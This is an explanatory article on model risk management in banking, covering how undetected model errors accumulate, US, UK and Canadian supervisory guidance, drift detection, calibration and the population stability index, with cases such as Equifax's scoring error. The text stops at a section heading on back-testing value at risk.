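# Model risk management and hidden error in decisions that depend on AI

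## What is model risk, and how can errors build up unseen?

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Bank supervisors treat it as a distinct risk. In model risk management, banks use policies, tests and review teams to find, limit and report this risk.

A model, in the broad sense, is any method that turns input data into an estimate, score, text or recommendation on which somebody bases a decision. Suppose a bank decides on 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. Its credit model estimates each applicant's probability of default from their income, existing debts and a credit score that the bank buys from an outside bureau. The bank approves applicants below a certain probability and refuses the rest. Supervisors define models differently. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, as revised in April 2026,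 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, while *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, includes judgement-based methods and AI. The broad sense is more useful here because a simple calculation with a wrong number in it can do as much damage as a bad statistical model.

When the bank started using its credit model, it accepted that about 2% of the decisions would be wrong. Some approved borrowers would default, and some refused applicants would have repaid. Everyone involved knows this, and the bank's prices allow for it. A hidden error is a mistake that already affects decisions but that nobody responsible has noticed. If the share of wrong decisions rises to 3% and the monthly reports look the same as before, the bank has a hidden error. The detection time is how long it takes to discover the error after it starts.

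### The two sources of model risk

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the supervisor of national banks), gives two main reasons why models cause harm. Either the model has fundamental errors and produces inaccurate outputs, or people use a sound model incorrectly or for something it does not suit.

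Errors of the first sort can enter at any stage from the choice of theory to the final code, or through the data. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), described one case in an order against Equifax, one of the bureaus that sell credit scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates scores. The change caused some scoring models to use a fixed date instead of the current one when working out date-based facts, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The mistake lasted until 8 April. Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low.

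A lender that bought those scores could have made bad offers even if its own model was sound. The model was one step in a decision chain, in which each person or system works from the output of the one before. In the example bank, the chain runs from the bureau's score to the credit model, then to a tool that sets the interest rate, then to a loan officer. A wrong score looks like any other score by the time it reaches the officer. Equifax also sold some of the wrong underlying facts, so scores that other companies computed from them may have been wrong too.

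Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies its personal-loan model to small businesses because it has nothing better, or unintentional. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that a bank may end up using a model outside the conditions for which it was built because markets or customers change. Drift is a change after approval in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make the model less accurate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the usual names for the two forms: data drift for a change in the inputs, and concept drift for a change in what the inputs imply about the outcome.

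Drift can make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate while barely affecting how well it ranks cases by risk. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, an American online lender, and then applied them to loans made in 2016. In the data, 15.6% of the 2013 loans and 23.3% of the 2016 loans defaulted. The models still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, stayed between roughly 0.61 and 0.66 throughout (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect). But the predicted probabilities missed the observed default rates in the 2016 loans by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting all the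 predictions by a single constant removed most of that gap.

A bank that watched only the ranking would have seen nothing wrong. The cause of the gap is less certain. The data set includes only loans that had already been repaid or defaulted, so some of the rise in defaults may come from which 2016 loans were included. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate that effect from a real change in borrowers.

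The pandemic provides an example whose cause is better understood. Income support and payment holidays raised many Americans' credit scores, and Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) studied the effects in a national sample of credit records in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*. The share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%. Among subprime borrowers, the share of car-loan balances at least 30 days overdue rose from 12% in late 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. When the researchers held each person's score at its late-2019 value, the 2023 figure was about 10%. Borrowers below 620 had therefore become a riskier group as its membership changed, and a lender that treated "below 620" as a fixed level of risk would have underestimated that risk even if its model had not changed.

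People can also misuse a model by trusting it too much. The example bank lets its loan officers overrule the model, but after two years in which it has nearly always seemed right, an officer with forty files to clear may follow whatever it recommends. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### How a hidden error accumulates

A single wrong loan decision is a small matter. A model repeats its mistake, though, on every applicant to whom it applies, for as long as nobody notices. The number of extra wrong decisions is therefore a product:

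extra wrong decisions = decisions per month × rise in the error rate × months until discovery

Suppose the error rate at the example bank, which makes 10,000 decisions a month, jumps from 2% to 3%, and the bank finds out after nine months. By then it has made 10,000 × 0.01 × 9 = 900 more wrong decisions than it expected. It expected 1,800 of its 90,000 decisions to be wrong, so the true total is 2,700.

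Such an error stays hidden because nobody can mark the decisions right or wrong yet, and most of the 900 come from that wait. If somebody could mark every decision at the end of the month, the rise of one percentage point would take the count of wrong decisions from about 200 to about 300. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by only about 14, so an analyst would spot the change in the first month.

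The simple product is correct only for a sudden jump in the error rate. Drift often comes on slowly, and then one has to add up each month's excess separately. If the error rate climbs in a straight line from 2% to 3% over the nine months, the total is about 450 extra wrong decisions, half as many as with a sudden jump. If it keeps climbing at the same pace and the bank discovers it only after eighteen months, the total is about 1,800. Doubling the detection time quadruples the total because the error rate is higher in the later months.

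Wrong decisions can reach a large total because a model makes many of them quickly or because an error lasts for years. Equifax's mistake lasted about three weeks and affected hundreds of thousands of people. The bank Wells Fargo used a tool to decide whether struggling homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms, and the tool overestimated attorneys' fees from March 2010 to April 2018. Fortune (2018), citing the bank's filing, reported that it wrongly turned down 870 customers. That is about nine a month, few enough to go unnoticed among ordinary refusals.

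According to the credit-union association NAFCU, Wells Fargo identified the calculation error in 2013 but concluded that it did not hurt borrowers' chances of a loan modification. The bank reversed that conclusion in March 2018. For counting wrong refusals, the relevant discovery date is 2018, because the error's effect on decisions stayed hidden until then.

### What lengthens detection time

Loans take time to go bad, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for final outcomes in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. If the example bank judged its model only on loans that were a full year old, it would make 1,200 extra wrong decisions before the first affected loan entered the statistics, or 3,600 if it waited three years. Banks can detect errors sooner by watching for early missed payments. The Federal Reserve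 and OCC recommended such early-warning measures for models with long horizons, as a supplement to the full comparison with outcomes.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines how delays in learning outcomes affect an alarm for declining performance, using a simulated model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than 5% did so soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately. It lagged by several simulation steps when outcomes were a week late, and never went off when they were a month late. The simulated period was only about 33 days long, which made the last result almost inevitable, but real outcomes in this field can take far longer than a month.

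While the bank waits for repayment outcomes, it can compare this month's applicants and scores with last year's. This catches many changes, but it cannot catch a change only in how applicants with given characteristics repay. Solozobov altered only the repayment outcomes in a large set of loan records, leaving the applicants' data alone. Every monitor that worked without outcomes gave exactly the same reading as before, because nothing it measured had changed.

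The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a wrong refusal causes no default and does not appear in the loss figures. Suppose 600 of the 900 extra mistakes were refusals of good customers. From its repayment records, the bank could then find at most the other 300, and the 600 could go undetected indefinitely.

The missing outcomes also make the model look better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that tested its model only on people it had already accepted. The test suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but on a representative sample of applicants the figure was about 21%. Only 30% of applicants in the simulation were good borrowers, so an ordinary bank should not expect a gap that large. The paper also used real loans from an online lender that had approved some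 applicants at random, which is rare because it costs money. For models whose true AUC was around 0.8, the estimate based only on accepted borrowers was off by about 0.12. The error in the estimated share of bad loans was three to four percentage points, much smaller than in the simulation.

Even a good check finds an error only when someone runs it. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* describes this problem in medical laboratories, where a fault that arises between two control measurements can go unnoticed while wrong results go out to patients. If the example bank reviewed its model once a year and the review never missed an error, an error starting on a random date would, on average, go undetected for six months and cause 600 extra wrong decisions.

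People who work with a model every day may notice odd cases long before errors show up in the statistics. Automation bias weakens this protection. Frequent overruling by loan officers is often a sign that a model needs revision, but officers who have stopped checking its results do not overrule them. The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may take favourable results as proof that the model is fine. A credit model that has become too lenient increases lending immediately, while the defaults come later, so a sales manager has little reason to complain about it. Customers whom the model wrongly refuses have reason to complain, but they cannot see the model.

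### Counting decisions and counting losses

Multiplying volume, error rate and time gives the number of wrong decisions, but not how serious each one is. Many of the people whose scores Equifax understated may have lost nothing, though the CFPB wrote that thousands may have received less favourable credit terms. At Wells Fargo, about 545 of the 870 wrong refusals ended in foreclosure. A regulatory order quoted in GlobeSt (2022) put the bank's repayments to customers for a wider group of mortgage errors at no less than $195 million.

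Losses can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose all 100 of the example bank's extra mistakes each month are bad loans, and each loan costs the bank the same amount every month until somebody discovers the problem. After nine months, the bank has 900 bad loans and has taken 4,500 monthly losses. After eighteen months, it has 1,800 bad loans and has taken 17,100 monthly losses. The number of loans has doubled, but the total loss has nearly quadrupled because the early loans keep losing money as new ones are added.

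Errors can also build up through loan prices. If the bank sets interest rates from the predicted probability of default, and that probability has drifted as it did in the LendingClub data, the bank charges for a default rate of 15.6% while facing one of 23.3%. It then charges too little interest on every loan, including those that borrowers repay in full and that nobody would count as mistakes.

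## What do bank regulators expect of a bank that uses models?

Regulators expect a bank to maintain a register of its models, rank them by risk, have independent staff test the riskier ones before anyone relies on them, and keep checking them until it retires them. They also expect a named person or team to be responsible for each step.

The Federal Reserve and OCC set the pattern on 4 April 2011 with guidance usually called SR 11-7 (the OCC's number is 2011-12). Earlier American guidance dealt mainly with validation, and SR 11-7 added how banks should build, use and govern models. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter, less prescriptive text, SR 26-2. The British counterpart is *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Canada's is OSFI's Guideline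 E-23. The authorities disagree about which firms and methods to cover, but they all expect much the same controls on a model. SR 11-7 no longer applies, but it is still useful for understanding several of the steps because it explains them most fully.

### From proposal to approval

Suppose the example bank wants a new credit model for personal loans. The head of personal lending proposes it and becomes the model owner, responsible for its development, use and performance. The owner first writes down the model's purpose. OSFI expects this statement to cover the model's scope and how staff will use its outputs. The owner might write that the model estimates the chance of default within two years on unsecured personal loans of up to $40,000, as a basis for approving or refusing them. Validators will later test the model against that purpose, and using it for anything else will require new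 analysis.

The owner also enters the model in the bank's register of models, called the model inventory. Under the Canadian guideline, a bank keeps basic details of every model it identifies, including its name, risk rating, owner, developer and origin, but the inventory is for models whose risk is more than negligible. For those, the bank should also record the approved uses, limitations, data sources, review dates and dependencies on other models. A good inventory lets a bank trace an error along a decision chain, for example by looking up which of its models used a credit bureau's scores after the bureau admits they were wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority also wants the inventory to compare each model's intended use with its actual use, which can help the bank notice if staff start using the personal-loan model for small businesses.

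The bank then ranks its models by risk, a step called tiering, so that the riskiest get the strictest controls. British banks rate each model on materiality and complexity. Materiality covers size, such as the number of customers affected, and the importance of the decisions the model supports. Complexity depends on the quality of the data, the method and how hard the model is to explain. A model that decides 120,000 loan applications a year would be in the top tier, and one that forecasts queues at branches would be near the bottom. In Canada the rating determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine a model, and how senior its approver must be. An owner in a hurry has a reason to argue for a low tier, and the British regulator expects validators to reassess the tier independently.

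The developers then build the model and test it on applicants and periods that they did not use to build it. The American agencies also expected them to try extreme inputs and to examine the effect on any other model that uses the results. At the example bank, that is the tool that sets interest rates. In the UK, developers also run plausible economic scenarios and compare the model with alternatives. This helps them find its operating boundaries, the range of conditions in which they can expect it to work. If nobody in the development data earned more than $150,000, its predictions for applicants who do are guesses. The developers must document all this well enough for an outside expert to reproduce the results.

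Validation is a check by people who did not develop the model and have no stake in its approval. They examine the theory, the data and the code, and compare the model's predictions with known outcomes. They may use the developers' tests if someone independent reviews those tests critically and adds others. Validators often use sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. If a 1% change in income doubles an applicant's estimated chance of default, the model is probably unstable. They also check whether the data represent the bank's own customers. At the example bank, they might object that the developers used data only from applicants whom the bank had accepted, which can make a model look better than it is.

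Validators make a recommendation, and someone else decides whether to approve the model. In Canada this is the model approver, often a committee. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if the bank has safeguards that compensate for them, or if those involved can justify using it anyway. The example bank's committee might approve the new model only for loans of up to $25,000, send applicants with short credit histories to a loan officer, and ask for another review in six months. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff had the authority to restrict a model's use, and banks were expected to reject a model whose defects they could not fix within its design.

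### What makes a challenge effective

A bank can meet regulators' other expectations on paper without anyone finding an error, so the Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" the guiding principle of their 2011 guidance. This means critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get the model changed. The agencies wrote that it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

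Validators have weak incentives to challenge a model if their bonuses depend on launching it on time. The agencies suggested separating validators from developers and tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as statistics, because someone who has never worked with personal loans may not know that a data field changed meaning when the bank redesigned its application form. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The agencies proposed that a practical sign of influence is a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. Managers should therefore be concerned if a validation team has approved every model unchanged for five years, although the developers may just be very good.

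In the UK, banks must show that validators report to different managers from the developers and owners, and validators must be able to take concerns to the board. The board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole system of managing that risk. Internal auditors check whether validators had the necessary skills and did their work on time, and whether the model inventory is complete, but they do not repeat the validation.

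### Changes, monitoring and retirement

The version of a model that runs on a bank's servers may differ from the version that was approved. OSFI expects banks to test the model in its live setting and to check that live data match the data used in development. Under the 2011 American guidance, only approved people could change the code, and banks had to log every change so that auditors could trace it. Equifax's wrong credit scores began with a change to the code on a server, which is the kind of event this control covers, but the control works only if someone also tests the change properly.

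When a model changes materially, validators review it again. They can use a test called parallel outcomes analysis, which runs the original and changed models side by side and compares both with what borrowers later did. If the changed model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. Some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects developers to test these for material changes that build up over time, because each adjustment may be too small to trigger a review.

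While the model is in use, the bank compares its performance with limits agreed in advance, and examines how often and why loan officers overrule it. In the UK, owners, users and validators share this work. If performance breaches the limits, the bank can recalibrate the model, restrict it or correct its output by hand. For example, if defaults run seven percentage points above the predictions, the bank can add seven points to every prediction while the developers look for the cause. This correction, called a post-model adjustment, is quick, but it can lead the bank to keep using a bad model instead of fixing it. British banks therefore need rules for removing adjustments, and should consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness point to a flawed design.

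Eventually the bank retires the model, perhaps because it has breached its limits too often or because the bank has stopped offering the product. Canada's bank regulator expects the bank to warn everyone who depends on the model, keep the model and its documents for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, and watch for effects on anything that used its output. If the example bank's pricing tool kept using the old model's last scores, retiring the model would cause a hidden error.

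### How the American rules changed in 2026

The 2026 guidance keeps most of these steps but gives much less detail on how to carry them out. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. The FDIC had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or unusual activities. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the OCC (2026) also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

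The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) compared the 2011 and 2026 American guidance in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year, and the board or its delegates were to approve the bank's policies annually. The 2026 guidance sets no fixed interval for validation and has no comparable list of duties for the board. It still requires "sufficient independence" for effective challenge, but omits the 2011 advice on pay.

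Banks now have a clearer way to decide which models are material, based on each model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally count as riskier. Either can make a model material, so a model that covers a small portfolio may still need close oversight. For an immaterial model, the bank may need only to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The bank judges a model's inherent risk separately, taking into account its complexity and any doubts about its data.

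Banks should still consider aggregate risk, the risk from all their models together. The example bank's credit model and pricing tool both rely on the same bureau score, and each might pass validation. If that score is wrong, the bank may approve the wrong people and charge them the wrong rates, and it won't be able to use either model to catch the other's mistake.

The new guidance also allows for cases where a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 guidance also allowed temporary exceptions but suggested controlling them with deadlines for finishing the validation, whereas the 2026 guidance mentions no deadline.

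The agencies also stated that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but as Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out, it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, and banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. A footnote in the new text still allows action against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has skipped validation must therefore show why the omission is unlawful or unsafe. That may be difficult when an error is hidden, because the losses that would prove the omission unsafe have not yet appeared. As part of a wider shift, the OCC and the FDIC adopted rules in August 2026 that direct examiners towards material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC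 finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

### Which firms and which models the rules cover

SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover the identification and tiering of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from models that perform poorly. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have the regulator's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover all of these firms' models, including those unrelated to capital. Each firm must assess itself against the principles at least once a year and report the results to its board. In its *LIAF01/26* amendments, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) clarified that a firm need not meet the principles to get the permission, and has twelve months to comply after getting it.

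From 1 May 2027, Canada's guideline will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, trust companies and branches of foreign banks, in proportion to their size and risk. Even small insurers will therefore have to identify their models, whereas Britain's SS1/23 does not apply to insurers.

The definitions of a model differ as well.

| | United States (2026) | United Kingdom (2023) | Canada (from May 2027) |
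|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories | Quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or statistical techniques, including AI |
| **Output** | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results in a form useful to the business |
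| **Simple or fixed-rule methods** | Outside the definition if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Outside the definition, but banks should consider model controls for complex rules with a material effect | No general exclusion; models with negligible risk may escape most controls |

A points system that experienced lenders drew up from their own judgement counts as a model in Canada. In the US, that depends on whether the system is complex and whether it applies a statistical, economic or financial theory, and two banks could reasonably disagree about it.

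The American definition of a model was wider in 2011 because it didn't include the word "complex". The agencies warned at the time that spreadsheets used to produce estimates were particularly prone to model risk. The 2026 text gives simple spreadsheet arithmetic as an example of what is not a model. This exclusion spares banks a great deal of paperwork on harmless calculations, but they still have to control such tools in some other way. They also have to do this for generative AI and AI agents, which the American guidance excludes. For AI in general, examiners have had a separate framework since November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI.

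### When the bank cannot see the code

Many banks buy models, and a vendor may refuse to reveal its code, data or method because competitors could copy them. Regulators do not accept this as a reason to skip validation. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own models. Under the 2011 American guidance, a bank had to obtain evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, what its limitations were, and when it might fail.

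The bank can also test a closed model by changing its inputs and checking how the output changes. Suppose the example bank had bought its credit model. Its validators could take an application, double the applicant's existing debts and leave everything else the same. The estimated chance of default should rise, and if it falls, the validators can ask the vendor to explain why. By repeating this with other inputs, they can learn a good deal about how the model behaves without seeing how it works.

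Banks can also run a month's applications through a second model and investigate the differences, which is called benchmarking. A difference may come from an error in either the vendor's model or the second one. The models may also agree but both be wrong because they rely on the same wrong data, as could have happened after Equifax's coding error. A useful benchmark for a bureau score would therefore need data from a different bureau.

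A bank can check a vendor's model most directly by comparing its predictions with how the bank's own borrowers repay. The vendor's test results may come from lenders with quite different customers. British and American regulators both expect banks to make this comparison, but repayment data arrive far too late to catch an error that lasts three weeks. To catch such an error, the bank depends on benchmarks, unusual movements in the scores, or the vendor admitting the mistake. Vendors also update their products, and OSFI includes new versions among the changes that banks should track.

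In 2011 the American agencies wanted banks to keep as much knowledge of vendor models in-house as possible, and to have a plan in case a vendor stopped supporting its model. The Federal Reserve and OCC dropped the explicit call for such plans in 2026. They still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results.

The agencies are also rewriting their broader guidance on suppliers. They published a proposal in September 2026. They will take comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

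## How do banks detect a model that is slowly getting worse?

Banks compare a model's current inputs and scores with those from when it was approved, and its predictions with borrowers' actual repayments. They can make the first comparison immediately, but it cannot show whether the predictions are right. To check that, banks have to wait months or years to see whether borrowers repay.

### What has changed

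Suppose the example bank starts advertising at universities, and the share of applicants under 25 doubles. This is data drift. The model may still predict well for each applicant if the developers had data on enough young borrowers. Now suppose the applicants look the same as last year, but rents have risen, so people with the same income and debts default more often. This is concept drift. The model gives these people the same scores as before, and the scores are now wrong. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, data drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

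Borrowers can cause concept drift by learning how a model works. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, one lender described customers who realised that using their accounts more often would raise their credit limits. A busy account then became weaker evidence that its owner could repay, and the lender added other measures, including an affordability check. One large Kenyan bank updated its models of customer behaviour every month to keep up with such changes.

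Inputs can also appear to change because of a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably cancel. If the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, the data show the same fall in listening, but the subscribers are no more likely to leave. The company might need to retrain its model in the first case, but in the second it should repair the data.

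Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's performance without knowing who had left. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. One common method gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. When listening had really fallen, this method's estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. When the matching had failed for half the customers, the method was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A bank therefore needs to check for data faults, such as missing values or tables that have stopped updating, before it estimates how much a change in inputs has harmed performance.

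### Testing ranking and calibration

Once a bank knows how its loans turned out, it can test how well the model ranks borrowers and whether its probabilities are right. For ranking, many credit analysts use the Gini coefficient instead of AUC. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a random ranking scores 0%, a model with an AUC of 0.65 scores 30%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. To test it, the bank groups borrowers with similar predictions and counts the defaults. Among 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default probability of 3%, about 30 should default, and chance typically moves that count by about five. If 60 default, the prediction was too low. A ranking test could miss this, because the order stays the same if every borrower's risk doubles. The example bank needs both tests because it uses the probabilities to set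 interest rates and to decide whom to refuse.

Calibration can fail well before ranking does. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four medical prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while the models stayed unchanged. One predicted whether a hospital patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme, with high-risk and low-risk patients differing less than the model predicts. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed almost nothing in the first six months. But in a system that used medical scans, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the slope fell only to 0.89, so watching calibration alone would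 not have been enough either.

If calibration has failed but ranking has not, the bank may be able to adjust the probabilities instead of building a new model. Shoeibi and colleagues examined this choice with the LendingClub loans, where the models from 2013 predicted too few defaults in 2016. They trained new models on 2016 loans and compared the old and new ones on other loans from that year. The new models' AUC was higher by at most 0.016, so rebuilding would have improved the ranking very little. The researchers then artificially changed some of the 2016 outcomes to test how much concept drift this comparison could detect. The result changed clearly only when they altered about 9% of the outcomes, and only for one of the three model types. A bank could therefore get a reassuring result despite moderate concept drift.

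Comparing a model's performance before and after launch can also mislead, because the bank starts accepting different people once it uses the model. Kritzinger and van Vuuren's *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring* describes a credit model with a Gini of 36% in development and 48% among accepted applicants after launch. Adjusting for the change in who was accepted raised the baseline from 36% to 45%, so most of the apparent improvement disappeared. If the Gini had then dropped to 42%, a bank still comparing it with 36% would have seen an improvement, even though the model had probably got worse.

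The bank can't run any of these tests until loans have had time to go bad. It can shorten the wait by tracking early missed payments, as long as it compares loans at the same age. For example, it can measure the share of each month's new loans that are 30 days overdue after six months. That still takes six months, and some borrowers who miss an early payment catch up. The bank has to look at the scores themselves to get a faster warning.

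### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, measures how much the distribution of scores has changed since a reference period. The bank divides the scores into bands, works out the share of people in each, and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the model was new, 50% of the borrowers the example bank approved were in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band. A year later, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

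| Score band | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

In each row, the difference and the logarithm have the same sign or are both zero, so their product is never negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another. Many banks treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These limits are customary, and Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) pointed out in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that nobody derived them from a statistical model.

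The result of 0.063 would not trigger an alert, but the change could be expensive. Suppose 0.5% of borrowers default in the low-risk band, 1% in the middle and 3% in the high-risk band. Moving 10% of borrowers from the low-risk to the high-risk band then raises the overall default rate from 1.15% to 1.4%, an increase of more than a fifth. About 13% would have to move for the index to reach 0.1.

In this example the model is still right about each borrower. Now suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the default rate doubles in every band. No band's share has changed, so the PSI is zero, even though the overall default rate has risen from 1.15% to 2.3%. PSI compares only the scores, and concept drift can happen without changing them. Criminals can exploit this weakness in fraud detection by designing fraudulent transactions that get ordinary-looking scores, as *Evidence Sufficiency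 Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes.

A high PSI doesn't prove that a model has failed, either. In Solozobov's analysis of LendingClub loans, the PSI of the scores rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018, three times the customary threshold for a major change. Yet models that Shoeibi and colleagues trained on 2013 loans ranked 2016 loans about as well as those from 2013. The two studies used different models and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Leest and colleagues' observation that measures of input drift are only weakly related to actual losses in performance.

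The index is also unreliable in small samples. Even if nothing has changed, the shares in each band usually differ slightly between two random samples, so the PSI averages roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/old sample size + 1/new sample size). With ten bands, that is about 0.002 if each sample has 10,000 people, but about 0.18 if the old sample is very large and the new one has only 50.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often this causes false alarms. He drew random daily samples from an unchanging set of records with 14 characteristics per person and raised an alarm when the PSI passed 0.2. There were false alarms on all 30 days of the test with 50 people a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. Some other methods gave few false alarms even in small samples, but a method can also give few alarms because it detects very little. One of them, maximum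 mean discrepancy, almost never detected the change when Singh raised people's recorded ages by up to 20 years.

A bank can reduce false alarms by calculating a margin of error for the PSI. Burakov and Sudjianto did this for weekly data on the number of credit inquiries per loan applicant. The PSI jumped in April 2020, but its margin of error was very wide because lockdowns had reduced applications to as few as 82 in one week. From May the PSI was lower but still elevated, and its margin of error excluded zero, so only the change from May was good evidence of drift. The example bank has enough applications each month to avoid most of this small-sample problem, but would face it if it calculated the PSI for each branch.

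### Drift in models already in use

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to predict which of its patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans with the original formula and compared them with outcomes from 2017 to 2021. Among the veterans the model ranked in the riskiest tenth, the share who had one of these outcomes fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the period, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The AUC and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the predicted probabilities became unreliable for the patients at highest risk.

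Most of the decline probably came from the outcomes becoming rarer. The share of veterans who died or went to hospital fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%, largely during the pandemic. The model flagged a tenth of veterans throughout, and that tenth included about 48% of these people at both the start and the end. Because there were fewer of them to find, more of the flags were false. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic, so the model's performance was stable for several years and then declined quickly.

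The false positives affected a measure that the health service used to judge its own work: the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among those who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%. Managers who looked only at the overall share could not have known that the mix of patients had changed.

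In Kopanitsa's four systems, the decline was more gradual, and there were warning signs before the outcomes were known. Calibration worsened as more inputs were missing when the model ran, for example because laboratory results were late. The decline was more strongly and consistently associated with missing inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and the study could not prove that the missing data caused the decline. Still, a bank can easily count missing inputs every day, while it may have to wait two years for defaults.

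Retraining a model on newer data may not stop the decline. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud-detection models lost between 24% and 30% of their F1 score over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the originals but also got worse over time. Some of the fall may have come from fraud becoming rarer during the test, which makes a high F1 harder to achieve.

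### Back-testing value at risk

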